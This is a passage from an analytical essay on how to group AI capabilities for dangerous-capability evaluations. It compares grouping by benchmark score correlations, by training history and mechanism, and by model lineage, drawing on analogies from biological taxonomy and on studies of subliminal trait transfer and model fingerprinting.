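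| Social and ethical judgement | Spotting abusive online comments |
| Precision and fidelity | Summarizing faithfully; solving mathematics problems |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Advanced science questions |

These groups often cut across subject matter. A test on legal contracts belongs with detecting paraphrases in news stories, while a harder set of legal questions belongs with medical exams. Mathematics goes with faithful summarizing, perhaps because a small mistake ruins the answer in both. Putting every legal test under one heading would therefore misrepresent how the scores behave, and "biology" on a list of dangerous capabilities could likewise combine abilities whose scores behave differently. This is the best argument for looking at scores before drawing up groups. The study doesn't show whether this is true of biology, though, because the tests that define its factors are ordinary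 benchmarks, none of which concerns weapons or hacking.

Maimon and colleagues checked in several ways whether the eight factors were an artifact of their data. They used principal angles to measure how far the factors moved. These angles are 0° when two sets of factors span the same space and 90° when the sets have nothing in common. They treated angles up to 25° as strong similarity.

Removing one test at a time moved the eight factors by at most 2.4°, and removing a random 30% of the models, in five separate runs, moved them by less than 14°. Extracting nine or ten factors left the original eight within 26° of their earlier positions, but extracting only six or seven merged some skills and lost others, with angles of 43° to 60°. Tests within a factor agreed well with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this agreement, was 0.84, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered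 good). The eight factors explained at least 62% of the variation in every test.

These checks support the overall structure more strongly than the individual skills. Principal angles compare the whole space that the factors span, and the team also rotated each new solution to match the original before comparing them. A fresh analysis could therefore find the same space but divide it into different skills. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the test that represents it best.

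Removing models at random is also a fairly weak test when 60 models come from 24 families, since relatives of the removed models usually stay in the sample. The team ran a stricter test on a separate collection of models that turn text into numerical codes for searching and sorting. They found six factors, and when they fitted them again on separate subsets of the models, the last two moved by more than 70°.

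They also compared the factors with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor values had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while the equivalent average from principal components had a correlation of 0.28. This supports choosing factor analysis over principal components, but it doesn't show that factors improve on the original test scores, because the plain average of those scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86.

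The factors could make testing cheaper. From a model's results on 12 tests, the team estimated its results on all 44. For 20 models left out of the analysis, the mean squared error was 0.095, on a scale where guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1. A similar shortcut could save a lot of money on tests of dangerous capabilities. The estimates were less accurate for newer models. When the factors came from 48 earlier models, the error was 0.10 for those models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for 12 later ones.

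### When better models are better at everything

A correlation between two skills may show only that some models are better than others at nearly everything. The problem is easiest to see in a small table of invented scores:

| | Finding software flaws | Repairing software | Virology questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
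| Model 4 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 66 |
| Model 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Scores on the tests of finding flaws and repairing software have a correlation of about 0.998. Virology scores have a correlation of 0.95 with finding flaws and 0.97 with repairing software. A single principal component accounts for about 98% of the variation in the three tests. By the usual standards, all three belong in one group, although few people would expect virology to be closely related to debugging.

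In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each model a general capability score based on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Results on tests of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity all tracked the general score closely. Grouping by raw similarity would therefore put all three in one group with ordinary exam questions, which wouldn't help much in deciding what to test.

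An obvious reply is to remove general ability first and look for similarity in what remains. Subtracting each model's average from its scores in the invented table gives:

| | Finding software flaws | Repairing software | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −4 | −2 | +6 |
| Model 2 | +4 | +2 | −6 |
| Model 3 | −4 | −2 | +6 |
| Model 4 | +4 | +2 | −6 |
| Model 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After each model's average is subtracted, the two software scores rise and fall together, and the virology score moves in the opposite direction. The subtraction partly forces this sensible-looking grouping, because the three numbers in each row must add up to zero. Whenever both software scores are above the model's average, the virology score must be below it.

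Even the agreement between the software tests could be an artefact. Suppose all three tests measured the same ability, but the virology test was less reliable. If a model gained 9 points on virology by luck, its average across the three tests would rise by 3 points. Its virology score would then be 6 points above its average and its software scores 3 points below. An unlucky model would show the opposite pattern. The two software tests would therefore move together only because neither was the unreliable one. Results from five models on three tests aren't enough to distinguish this from a real software skill.

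It is safer to adjust for something that isn't calculated from the same scores, such as a model's size. Kearns did this for 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks, predicting each score from the number of parameters and then correlating the parts that size didn't explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the similarity, but most of it remained.

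Kearns also found that an ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation, and suspected that it mostly reflected size. A model that included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But using the curves without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have come largely from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

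Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Across 96 recent model configurations with scores on all 12 tests, the first factor still accounted for 59.6% of the variation the tests had in common after this adjustment, down from 74.5% before it. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data are compatible with no change.

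By contrast, Maimon and colleagues found that only one of their eight factors, truthful instruction-following, correlated noticeably with model size. They attributed the differences on the other seven to how closely a model's training matched the skill. However, the open models in their sample covered a fairly narrow range of sizes, which would tend to hide an effect of size.

Whether to adjust the correlation depends on what the tester wants to know. If the models range from tiny to the largest, the raw correlation is the right one for guessing whether a model that is strong at hacking will also be strong at virology. But a company testing its newest model usually wants to compare it with rivals of about the same size and age, and the adjusted correlation is more relevant for that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks in its data that cover many years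 of models tend to correlate highly with each other, because models far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any test.

Adjusting scores for date can also remove real progress because, as Zhu points out, later models are better. If hacking and virology both improved because models became better at long chains of reasoning, the adjustment would hide a good reason to expect them to improve together again.

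Benchmark scores show some structure beyond general ability. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. The difference favors grouping by similarity, but it is small.

### Choosing and weighting the tests

The average in the invented table depends on which tests it includes. If a tester adds a second virology test and every model scores the same as on the first, Model 1's average rises from 14 to 15.5 and Model 2's falls from 26 to 24.5. With enough virology tests, the two models would look almost equal, and "general ability" would mostly mean virology.

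Pheneticists weighted all traits equally, so their choice of traits determined how much each feature of an organism counted. Factor analysis has the same problem. Someone who added five versions of one hacking puzzle to the table would probably find a factor for that puzzle.

Published results vary with the tests used. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. In *CogBattery* (2026), which used tasks from human psychology such as recalling lists of words, the first component accounted for only 39%. The two studies also used different models and methods, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. But within *CogBattery*, parallel analysis found two dimensions in one set of scores and only one in a set of 12 key scores. Other studies also differ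 in the number of factors they find.

A test's format can affect how capabilities are grouped as much as its content does. Maimon and colleagues found that multiple-choice and yes/no tests mostly loaded on some factors and free-text tests on others. Difficulty also affected the grouping, often more than subject matter did. If a developer tested virology and chemistry with multiple-choice questions and hacking with practical exercises, virology and chemistry might form a group simply because both tests were multiple choice.

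A group of hacking tests that agree with each other may still be a poor guide to the capability that would cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code don't reliably carry over to attacks where the code is hidden. Most hacking tests also cover isolated skills, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

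The usual reply is that analysts can set rules for choosing tests before they look at the results. Zhu kept only tests that at least 60 models had taken, and only models with scores on at least eight of the 13 tests that qualified. Setting such rules in advance makes it much harder to choose, even unconsciously, tests that produce a preferred answer. Analysts can also look for near-duplicate tests. Maimon and colleagues treat a test as probably redundant if its correlation with another is above 0.90, or if the other tests together explain more than 80% of its variation.

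Neither rule makes the collection of tests representative, and a rule about coverage favours older tests. Zhu's rule excluded a test of complex office work that had scores for only 26 models. The most worrying capabilities probably have the newest and least widely used tests, some of which are private. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on one of Meta's models, lists public tests of biological knowledge alongside private ones that directly concern harmful biological agents. Researchers outside the company can't add the private results to a shared table. At present, grouping by similarity works best for ordinary skills, which have plenty of scores, and worst for dangerous capabilities.

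### When developers train for both skills

Two skills can also rise together because developers work on both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

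The essay does find what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's strengths depend on what its developer chose to work on. After the first principal component, which captures about half the variation, there is a weaker second one of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself, and this apparently hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

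The reason two capability scores rise together matters when a developer does something unusual. Suppose hacking and virology scores rise together only because every large company buys training data for both. A company that specializes in security software could then produce a model that scores 90 on finding flaws and 20 on virology. A tester could not have foreseen this from the earlier correlations.

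In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo raises a similar problem with lists of human abilities. A list that psychologists derive from human test results can combine different abilities that happen to go together in people. Chess and Go seem similar, yet AI took about 20 years to get from superhuman chess to human-level Go, and it used a completely different approach. Hernández-Orallo prefers a list of 14 abilities for both people and machines. The main test for separating two abilities is whether some system could conceivably master one and fail at the other, for instance because they rely on different mechanisms. This moves the list partway from grouping by observed similarity towards grouping by mechanism.

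A defender of similarity grouping can answer that a correlation between two skills is useful to testers even if nothing guarantees it. As long as nearly every developer trains its models for both skills, a high score on one remains good evidence of a high score on the other. This is a reasonable answer for the large general-purpose models that most safety testing covers. It is riskier when testers use the correlation to skip a test, because they then stop collecting the scores that would reveal a change in it.

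Testers could reduce the risk by still running both tests occasionally, particularly on models whose developers have changed how they train them. But testers would then need to find out how developers train their models, which similarity grouping was supposed to make unnecessary.

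## The case for grouping capabilities by training history and mechanism

If testers must look into a model's training before they can trust a correlation, they could group capabilities by origin from the start, putting together those that share training or a mechanism. Nobody appears to have proposed organizing a list of dangerous capabilities this way. But philosophers have proposed it for emotions and other psychological categories, and some machine learning researchers already group skills by how models learn them. The case for grouping dangerous capabilities by origin has to draw on these two sources.

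### Why a common cause should help with prediction

The blog post *Homology and analogy* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010) illustrates the basic argument with biological classification. Lions, some fungi and some plants are all predators, so if we know that two organisms are predators, we can infer only that each eats other organisms. We can expect any two raptors, however, to have hooked beaks, strong claws and flight feathers. A biologist who discovers an enzyme in one raptor can also reasonably expect to find it in others, since they may all have inherited it. Finding an enzyme in one predator gives no such reason to expect it in other predators.

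Commenters pointed out that falcons are more closely related to parrots than to hawks, so "raptor", as the post used the word, is not a complete family. Yet hawks and falcons both have hooked beaks and strong claws. Grouping them as raptors therefore led to good predictions about those traits, even though the group's members lacked the exclusive common ancestry that supposedly justified the predictions.

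The philosopher Paul Griffiths applied the argument to psychology in 1997. Many theories define an emotion by its function, so that fear is whatever state makes an animal avoid danger. Griffiths thought this was like grouping insect wings with bird wings. Murphy (2012), in *Cognitive Homology*, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Traits inherited from a common ancestor tend to have similar underlying causes, so what researchers learn about one tends to hold for the others.
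2. Traits grouped by function don't tend to have similar underlying causes.
3. A science of emotions needs categories whose members do.
4. So it should group emotions by inheritance.

An insect's wing and a bird's wing move in similar ways, but they differ in their parts, their development and how they produce flight. A bat's wing and a human arm do different jobs, yet they have much the same bones and tissues. Common ancestry also explains why scientists study fear in rats. If rats and humans inherited their fear from a common ancestor, an experiment on a rat's brain is evidence about the human brain too. Griffiths argues in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind* that current models of evolution justify extending results from one trait to another when the two share an ancestor, but not when they merely have the same function.

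The second step is the weakest. Any wing has to produce lift, so some facts about airflow hold for every wing, whatever its ancestry. There may likewise be only a few ways to do a demanding task, in which case function alone would be a decent guide to mechanism. Researchers have begun comparing the mechanisms of different models to find out how often this happens in neural networks.

For AI, the argument is strongest when two models do equally well on a test for different reasons. Suppose two models each solve 70% of a set of hacking puzzles, one because it has memorized published attacks and the other because it can work out what an unfamiliar program does. Only the second is likely to find flaws in software that nobody has attacked before. Conversely, suppose a developer trains a model to carry out plans with hundreds of steps, and its scores in hacking and in planning laboratory work both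 rise. A tester who knows why they rose can also expect the model to have improved at running a months-long fraud, even if no test of that exists.

In *Psychological categories as homologies*, Ereshefsky (2007) defends a version of the argument based on the study of animal behaviour. Ereshefsky treats homology as sameness rather than similarity, so two instances of one behaviour may look quite different. For example, males of two species of *Tilapia* fish wag their tails differently, but biologists count the movements as the same behaviour because they occur at the same point in courtship.

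Biologists also look for complexity, since an elaborate behaviour such as weaving a web is unlikely to have evolved twice. They also look for intermediate forms that connect one version of a behaviour to another. AI developers can find intermediate forms more easily than biologists, because they can save copies of a model throughout its training.

Ereshefsky still sees a use for functional categories. "Wing" is a good category, but it contains four separate homologies (the wings of birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects), and a biologist should separate them before explaining any of them. Similarly, a developer could keep "hacking" as a heading and divide it into skills with different origins.

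### History and mechanism can come apart

In biology, traits with a shared history can have different mechanisms. Ereshefsky notes that humans and chickens inherited their digits from a common ancestor, but that different developmental processes now produce them. Some grasshoppers sing by rubbing their forewings with their legs, and others by rubbing their legs with their mandibles, although biologists regard the songs as homologous. Traits can also share a mechanism without sharing a history. The gene *Pax-6* starts the development of eyes in both mammals and flies, but the eyes are not homologous.

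An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with capabilities:

| Skill | Main source in training | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Security manuals | Working out what a program does |
| Writing deceptive emails | Security manuals | Imitating a writer's tone |
| Repairing ordinary software | Programming textbooks | Working out what a program does |

Grouping by training history puts finding software flaws with writing deceptive emails, because the model learned both partly from security manuals. If the developer leaves those manuals out of the next model's training data, that model will probably be worse at both. Grouping by mechanism puts finding flaws with repairing software, because both use the components that work out what a program does. If the developer disables those components, the existing model will get worse at both. So the more useful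 grouping depends on whether the developer plans to change the training data or the finished model.

Even "the same mechanism" is ambiguous. Griffiths imagines a company whose sales and accounts departments have separate mail servers running identical software. The servers do the same computation, but when one breaks down, only one department loses its email. Two skills in a neural network could likewise use the same kind of computation in different sets of weights, so removing one skill would leave the other intact.

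Griffiths argues mainly from mechanism and treats common ancestry as a reason to expect similar mechanisms. Ancestry is an imperfect guide to mechanism even in closely studied animals. Murphy gives the example of the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. All vertebrates inherited it, but it forms quite differently in fish and mice.

Murphy also points out that biologists understand homology well when they compare one trait across species, such as fear in rats and humans, but less well when they compare two traits of the same individual, such as a person's abilities in language and music. The second comparison involves serial homology, in which an organism repeats or reuses an existing structure. This difficulty matters more for lists of capabilities, which mostly need the second kind of comparison to establish whether hacking and programming belong together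 within one model. The best-supported part of the biological argument therefore applies more directly to grouping models than to grouping capabilities.

### Grouping skills by how a model learns them

Researchers can look for shared origins by watching a model learn. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts each piece of text. The average loss usually falls smoothly during training, but this can hide sudden improvements on particular examples. If two examples depend on the same skill, the model should improve on both when it acquires that skill.

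Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on a small model with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. To add 147 and 285, the model has to write 2 in the units column and carry 1, because 7 + 5 = 12. It then has to add the carried 1 in the tens column, where 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. Predicting a digit can therefore involve two skills, adding the column's digits and including a carry.

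The team tracked the loss on 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 sums and grouped digits whose losses fell in similar ways. This largely sorted the digits by column, because the model learned different columns at different times. But the grouping did not separate out the digits that needed a carry. Even in the group with the largest share of them, only 51% of the digits needed one.

The team then separated each digit's loss into parts. Each training step changes all the weights at once, which amounts to moving the model a short distance in a space with one dimension per weight. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose 50 directions in this space, mostly directions in which the loss curved sharply, and estimated how much each direction contributed to the change in each digit's loss. To a first approximation,

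contribution of a direction = slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction.

If the slope along a direction is −0.5 and the weights move 0.2 units along it, that movement lowers the loss by 0.1. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. Adding up the contributions over training gives a separate learning curve for each digit in each direction. The team clustered the curves one direction at a time, so a digit could belong to a "tens column" group in one direction and a "carrying" group in another.

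With this method, 97.3% of the digits in the best cluster needed a carry. An older method that divides the loss among individual weights reached 79.2%. Clustering in many directions gives more chances to find one nearly pure cluster, which probably raises the best figure a little. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the second direction alone produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry.

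They also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster, for example, contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These are very simple skills compared with hacking. The method also needs copies of the model saved frequently throughout training, and applying it to a large model would take a lot of computation.

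POLCA still groups by similarity, but it compares learning curves rather than test scores. It relies on the assumption that similar curves reflect a shared skill, which could be wrong if a model happened to learn two separate skills at the same time. Looking at separate directions makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another approach is to ask how training on one example would affect another. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers showing how its loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* are the gradients of two examples, a small training step of size η on example *i* changes the loss on example *j* by about

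−η (*gᵢ* · *gⱼ*).

Learning one example helps the model with the other when the product *gᵢ* · *gⱼ* is positive, and makes the model worse at the other when it is negative. In a model with two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the examples help each other. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a product of 0, so a small step on one example has almost no effect on the other. Researchers usually divide the product by the lengths of the two gradients to get their cosine similarity, which is 0.96 for the first pair.

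*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure, gradient similarity, with similarity of meaning for 500 pairs of texts, using Llama 2-7B. It measured similarity of meaning using a standard numerical representation of the texts' content. The paper describes the correlation between the two as poor but gives no coefficient.

They also clustered a mixture of training examples from finance, creative writing, programming and mathematics by gradient. Some of the seven clusters mixed subjects. One combined programming terms such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", and another combined prime numbers and matrices with programming loops. The team then trained a small add-on to the model for each cluster and sent each question to the most suitable one. Accuracy on the mixture was 59.1%, compared with 53.3% when they clustered the examples by content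 and 48.1% when they trained one add-on on everything. The comparison between the two clustering methods isn't perfectly even, because clustering by content used five clusters instead of seven. On a separate set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 46.8% with gradient clusters and 32.9% with content clusters.

These results are evidence against grouping skills by subject matter, but not against grouping them by test scores, which Sridharan and colleagues didn't try. Gradients depend on the model's current weights, so they show what further training would do rather than how the model acquired the skills it has. Knowing the effect of further training may be more useful to a developer about to train a model on a large set of programming problems, because the product of the gradients roughly indicates whether that training would also improve hacking.

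### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes a model's history shows something that isn't apparent from its training data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on outputs unrelated to the trait. A researcher might give a teacher a preference for owls, have it generate lists of numbers, remove anything that isn't a number, and train a student on the rest. The student then names owls more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

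The first study, which Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, seemed to tie this effect closely to descent. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the trait did not pass between models whose training had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues also had a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original experiments also found transfer between models that behaved alike but were not copies of the same base.

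This looked like strong support for origin grouping, because a tester who knew a model's ancestry could predict something that neither the content of its training data nor its earlier behaviour would reveal. Tang and colleagues weakened that support in October 2026. They trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways, and counted how often a student ended up with a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than any student in a control group:

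| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
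| OLMo: different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Pythia and OLMo are two families of small open models. Transfer occurred more often than chance in every row, so teacher and student don't need the same starting weights, training text or architecture for it to happen. But it was much weaker between different models, so a common origin still made a large difference.

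That difference mostly disappeared when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave every possible next word, instead of from lists of numbers. Students whose teachers came from the same model as they did then had no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence against descent mattering than it seems, because the student could learn directly from the teacher's raised probabilities for animal words. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues removed those words from what the student learned, and almost no transfer remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

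They also found a simple way for a trait to pass between models through numbers. Some teacher models favoured certain numbers, and random lists of numbers with the same frequencies produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. A trait can therefore spread without inherited weights. This counts against treating descent as the only relevant kind of origin, but not against the argument from a common cause, because the student still got the trait from the teacher.

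Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through a chain of ten models. Each model started as a copy of the same base model and was trained only on numbers generated by the previous model in the chain. The share of answers about animals that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten, while the unmodified base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede a conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference, and adding one such model's shift to the base model made it mention owls.

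A tester who saw only how the tenth-generation models behaved without those instructions would have grouped them with the base model. Their history would have given a reason to look further. But the standard instructions were enough to bring out the trait, so a more thorough behavioural test would also have found it. The three chains were not a random sample, since the team chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter.

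Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether traits transfer together from one model to another. They gave each teacher model one of 30 favourites, each a colour, animal or city, and trained a student on the teacher's outputs unrelated to that favourite. They then measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers had changed, using the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, so that a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%.

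Related traits rose together. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In all 30 combinations of model, subject and training method, traits in the same group, such as shades of one colour or cities in one region, gained more from each other than from traits in other groups. In 75.3% of cases, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Random gains would have produced this result in about 97% of cases, because each teacher's trait was compared with 29 others.

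So one piece of training can change a whole group of related traits, as a tester who groups traits by origin would expect. But Zhao and Zhong had drawn up the groups in advance by ordinary resemblance, so grouping by similarity would have led to much the same prediction. Two of their methods for predicting the transfer provide a better argument for looking at mechanism. One compared how the traits altered the numbers a teacher was likely to generate. The other added the change in the teacher's internal activity to an untrained student and measured the effect on its answers. The measure based on internal activity correlated more strongly with the actual transfer in all 12 settings they compared (0.35 to 0.81, against 0.28 to 0.72 for the measure based on outputs). But it had an advantage, because it relied on the student's answers to the same questions used to measure the transfer.

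All three studies are about preferences, which are tendencies rather than capabilities. None shows that a model can learn to hack from lists of numbers. Zhao and Zhong also studied only teachers and students that started from the same model.

### When developers keep training records secret

Outsiders usually can't group capabilities by origin directly because the leading developers are secretive. Published records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for a set of public Pythia models after finding that the models, supposedly trained from different random starting weights, had all started from the same ones.

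One response is to infer a model's lineage from its behaviour. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models trivial questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at producing random answers, and each has its own biases. One version of Alibaba's Qwen answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner used ten kinds of question in four languages, usually with 30 repetitions, and measured how much each pair of models' answers differed. The study cost less than $35.

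Assigning each model to the family of its closest match was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when Bruckner divided all the models into 19 clusters, the clusters hardly matched the documented families, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the result expected by chance. This was partly because one "family" was a collection of 17 unrelated models labelled "other". Further training can also hide a model's ancestry. A model that Nvidia made from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama.

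Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, developed a more detailed fingerprint. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and recorded the 20 most likely next words or word fragments, as read from each model's internal state shortly before its final output. To compare two lists, they divided the number of entries the lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both. For example, two lists that share 10 entries contain 30 distinct entries, so they score 0.33.

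Unrelated models scored 0.22 on average, and models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.39 with that base. But models trained on identical data without sharing weights scored 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last two figures were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. There were only three pairs of each kind, although models that other organizations had trained on the same text also scored well above unrelated ones. Two models with a high score therefore probably share some history, but the score doesn't show whether they share weights or data.

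Using fingerprints to recover lineage isn't circular as long as the tester infers ancestry from answers about random numbers and uses it to predict something else, such as skill at hacking. Wiley defended cladistics in a similar way against Sokal and Sneath's charge of circular reasoning. The larger limitation is that a fingerprint identifies a model's relatives but doesn't show which training produced which skill.

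### Models with more than one parent

A family tree works only if each new branch grows from a single older one. Merged models clearly break this rule, and distilled models break it less obviously. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made a set of smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. Each descends from two models, a base that supplied its starting weights and a teacher that supplied its new training data.

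No single tree can group models both by their base model and by the teacher whose outputs they were trained on. Suppose model A is a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, model B is a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, and model C is a Qwen model with no connection to R1. Grouping by base puts A with C, and grouping by teacher puts A with B. On a tree, if two groups share a member, one must contain the other. These two groups share A, but neither contains the other.

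Wu and colleagues ran into this problem. They left pairs of R1-trained Qwen models out of their main comparison because the models had the same teacher but different bases. When they tried to identify the bases of five R1-trained models by fingerprint, the correct base was among the two closest matches for all five but was the closest match for only one. For one of the others, the closest match was another R1-trained model with a different base.

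Archaeologists have argued over a similar problem, because some of them use cladistics to draw family trees of spear points and other artefacts. Gabora, Leijnen and colleagues (2011), in *A Non-Phylogenetic Conceptual Network Architecture for Organizing Classes of Material Artifacts*, object that makers constantly combine ideas from different sources. They suggest that the traffic light has at least two ancestors, the streetlight, which contributed the technology, and the car, which created the need. They add that an artefact usually has one main use, so unrelated makers can easily arrive at the same design, whereas an animal has to solve so many problems that unrelated species are unlikely to solve them all in the same way. Defenders of the trees reply that such blending was not widespread in prehistory. Gabora and colleagues answer that the defenders reached this conclusion by studying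 artefacts that were almost identical to begin with.

AI models are easier to classify by ancestry than artefacts are. Gabora and colleagues complain that it can be arbitrary whether two artefacts have a common ancestor, but whether a developer started from Llama's weights is a matter of fact, even when the developer keeps it secret. However, although a general-purpose model resembles an animal in having to do many things, a single capability is more like a tool with one use, so two models may have got similar hacking skills from different sources.

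A model can have several parents, which is a serious objection to arranging models in a tree but a weaker one to grouping capabilities by origin, because the argument from a common cause doesn't require a tree. A model can get its knowledge of chemistry from its base model and its habit of reasoning step by step from its teacher. A tester could then use the base model's relatives to predict its chemistry and the teacher's other students to predict its reasoning. However, the tester has to know which parent each capability came from, as well as which models the parents are. A capability that depends on both parents, as planning a chemical synthesis probably would, belongs in both groups.

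## The case for mixed groupings and groupings by purpose

Some biologists and philosophers refused to choose between similarity and descent. Traditional taxonomists used both. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed grouping things by similarities that some cause keeps together. Others held that no grouping is best for everything, so people should group things according to their purpose. People who design tests of dangerous capabilities often take this last approach. Nobody seems to have applied the traditional taxonomists' or Boyd's ideas to a list of such capabilities, so that part of the case is a reconstruction.

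### Using descent and amount of change together

The traditionalist Ernst Mayr kept birds apart from reptiles and still defended doing so after most systematists had stopped. Mayr and Bock (2002), in *Classifications and other ordering systems*, argue that a classification should group similar things so that people can store information about them and make reasonable guesses about features nobody has studied. In their view, Hennig's groups don't meet this standard because the members of a branch need not be similar. They call Hennig's method "cladification" and contrast it with "Darwinian classification", which uses both similarity and common descent.

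A taxonomist first sorts organisms into provisional groups by similarity, then checks each group against the family tree and breaks up any whose members evolved their similarities independently. A group of birds and bats would fail this check. A group passes if its members inherited their similarities from a common ancestor that also belongs in the group, even if some of that ancestor's descendants are classified elsewhere. The taxonomist then assigns each group a rank, partly by how much it has changed.

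In the earlier example of the lizard, the crocodile and the bird, the taxonomist's first step is to join the crocodile to the lizard, as the pheneticists' clustering did. The second step is to keep the pair together, because they inherited their resemblance from an ancestor of all three animals. The bird has six changes of its own and gets a separate class. If the bird had only one change, it would resemble the crocodile much more than the lizard does, and the taxonomist would put the crocodile and the bird together.

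The cladists' main objection is that such a classification doesn't show which criterion produced a given group. Ward and colleagues call it "a confounding mix" of relatedness and degree of divergence. Someone who reads that crocodiles and lizards are in one class and birds in another might conclude that crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with lizards than with birds, when birds are in a separate class because they have changed a lot. Ward and colleagues add that different traits change at different rates, so a lineage may look very distinct by one set of traits and ordinary by another.

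Mayr and Bock's partial answer is that family trees are just as useful as classifications, so a biologist who wants the order of branching can look at the tree. The information isn't lost, but the names can still mislead a reader who doesn't have the tree.

OpenAI's rule groups fine-tuned models by descent unless there is a significant jump in ability. This is quite close to Mayr's approach, and in both cases it is unclear how large a change must be to override descent.

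A mixed list of capabilities could work similarly. It would first group capabilities on which models' scores are similar, then separate any that had become similar for unrelated reasons, and give a separate heading to any skill that had become very different from skills with the same origin. Hacking might get its own heading if it advanced well beyond the ordinary programming it grew out of.

The cladists' objection is easier to answer here than in biology. An animal has one official name, which can't show why the taxonomist drew the group that way. A developer's list can record where a skill came from and how far it has changed in separate columns, and the developer can decide in advance how many points on which test count as a large change. But the developer then has two groupings, and still has to choose which to use when they differ.

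### Similarities that a cause keeps together

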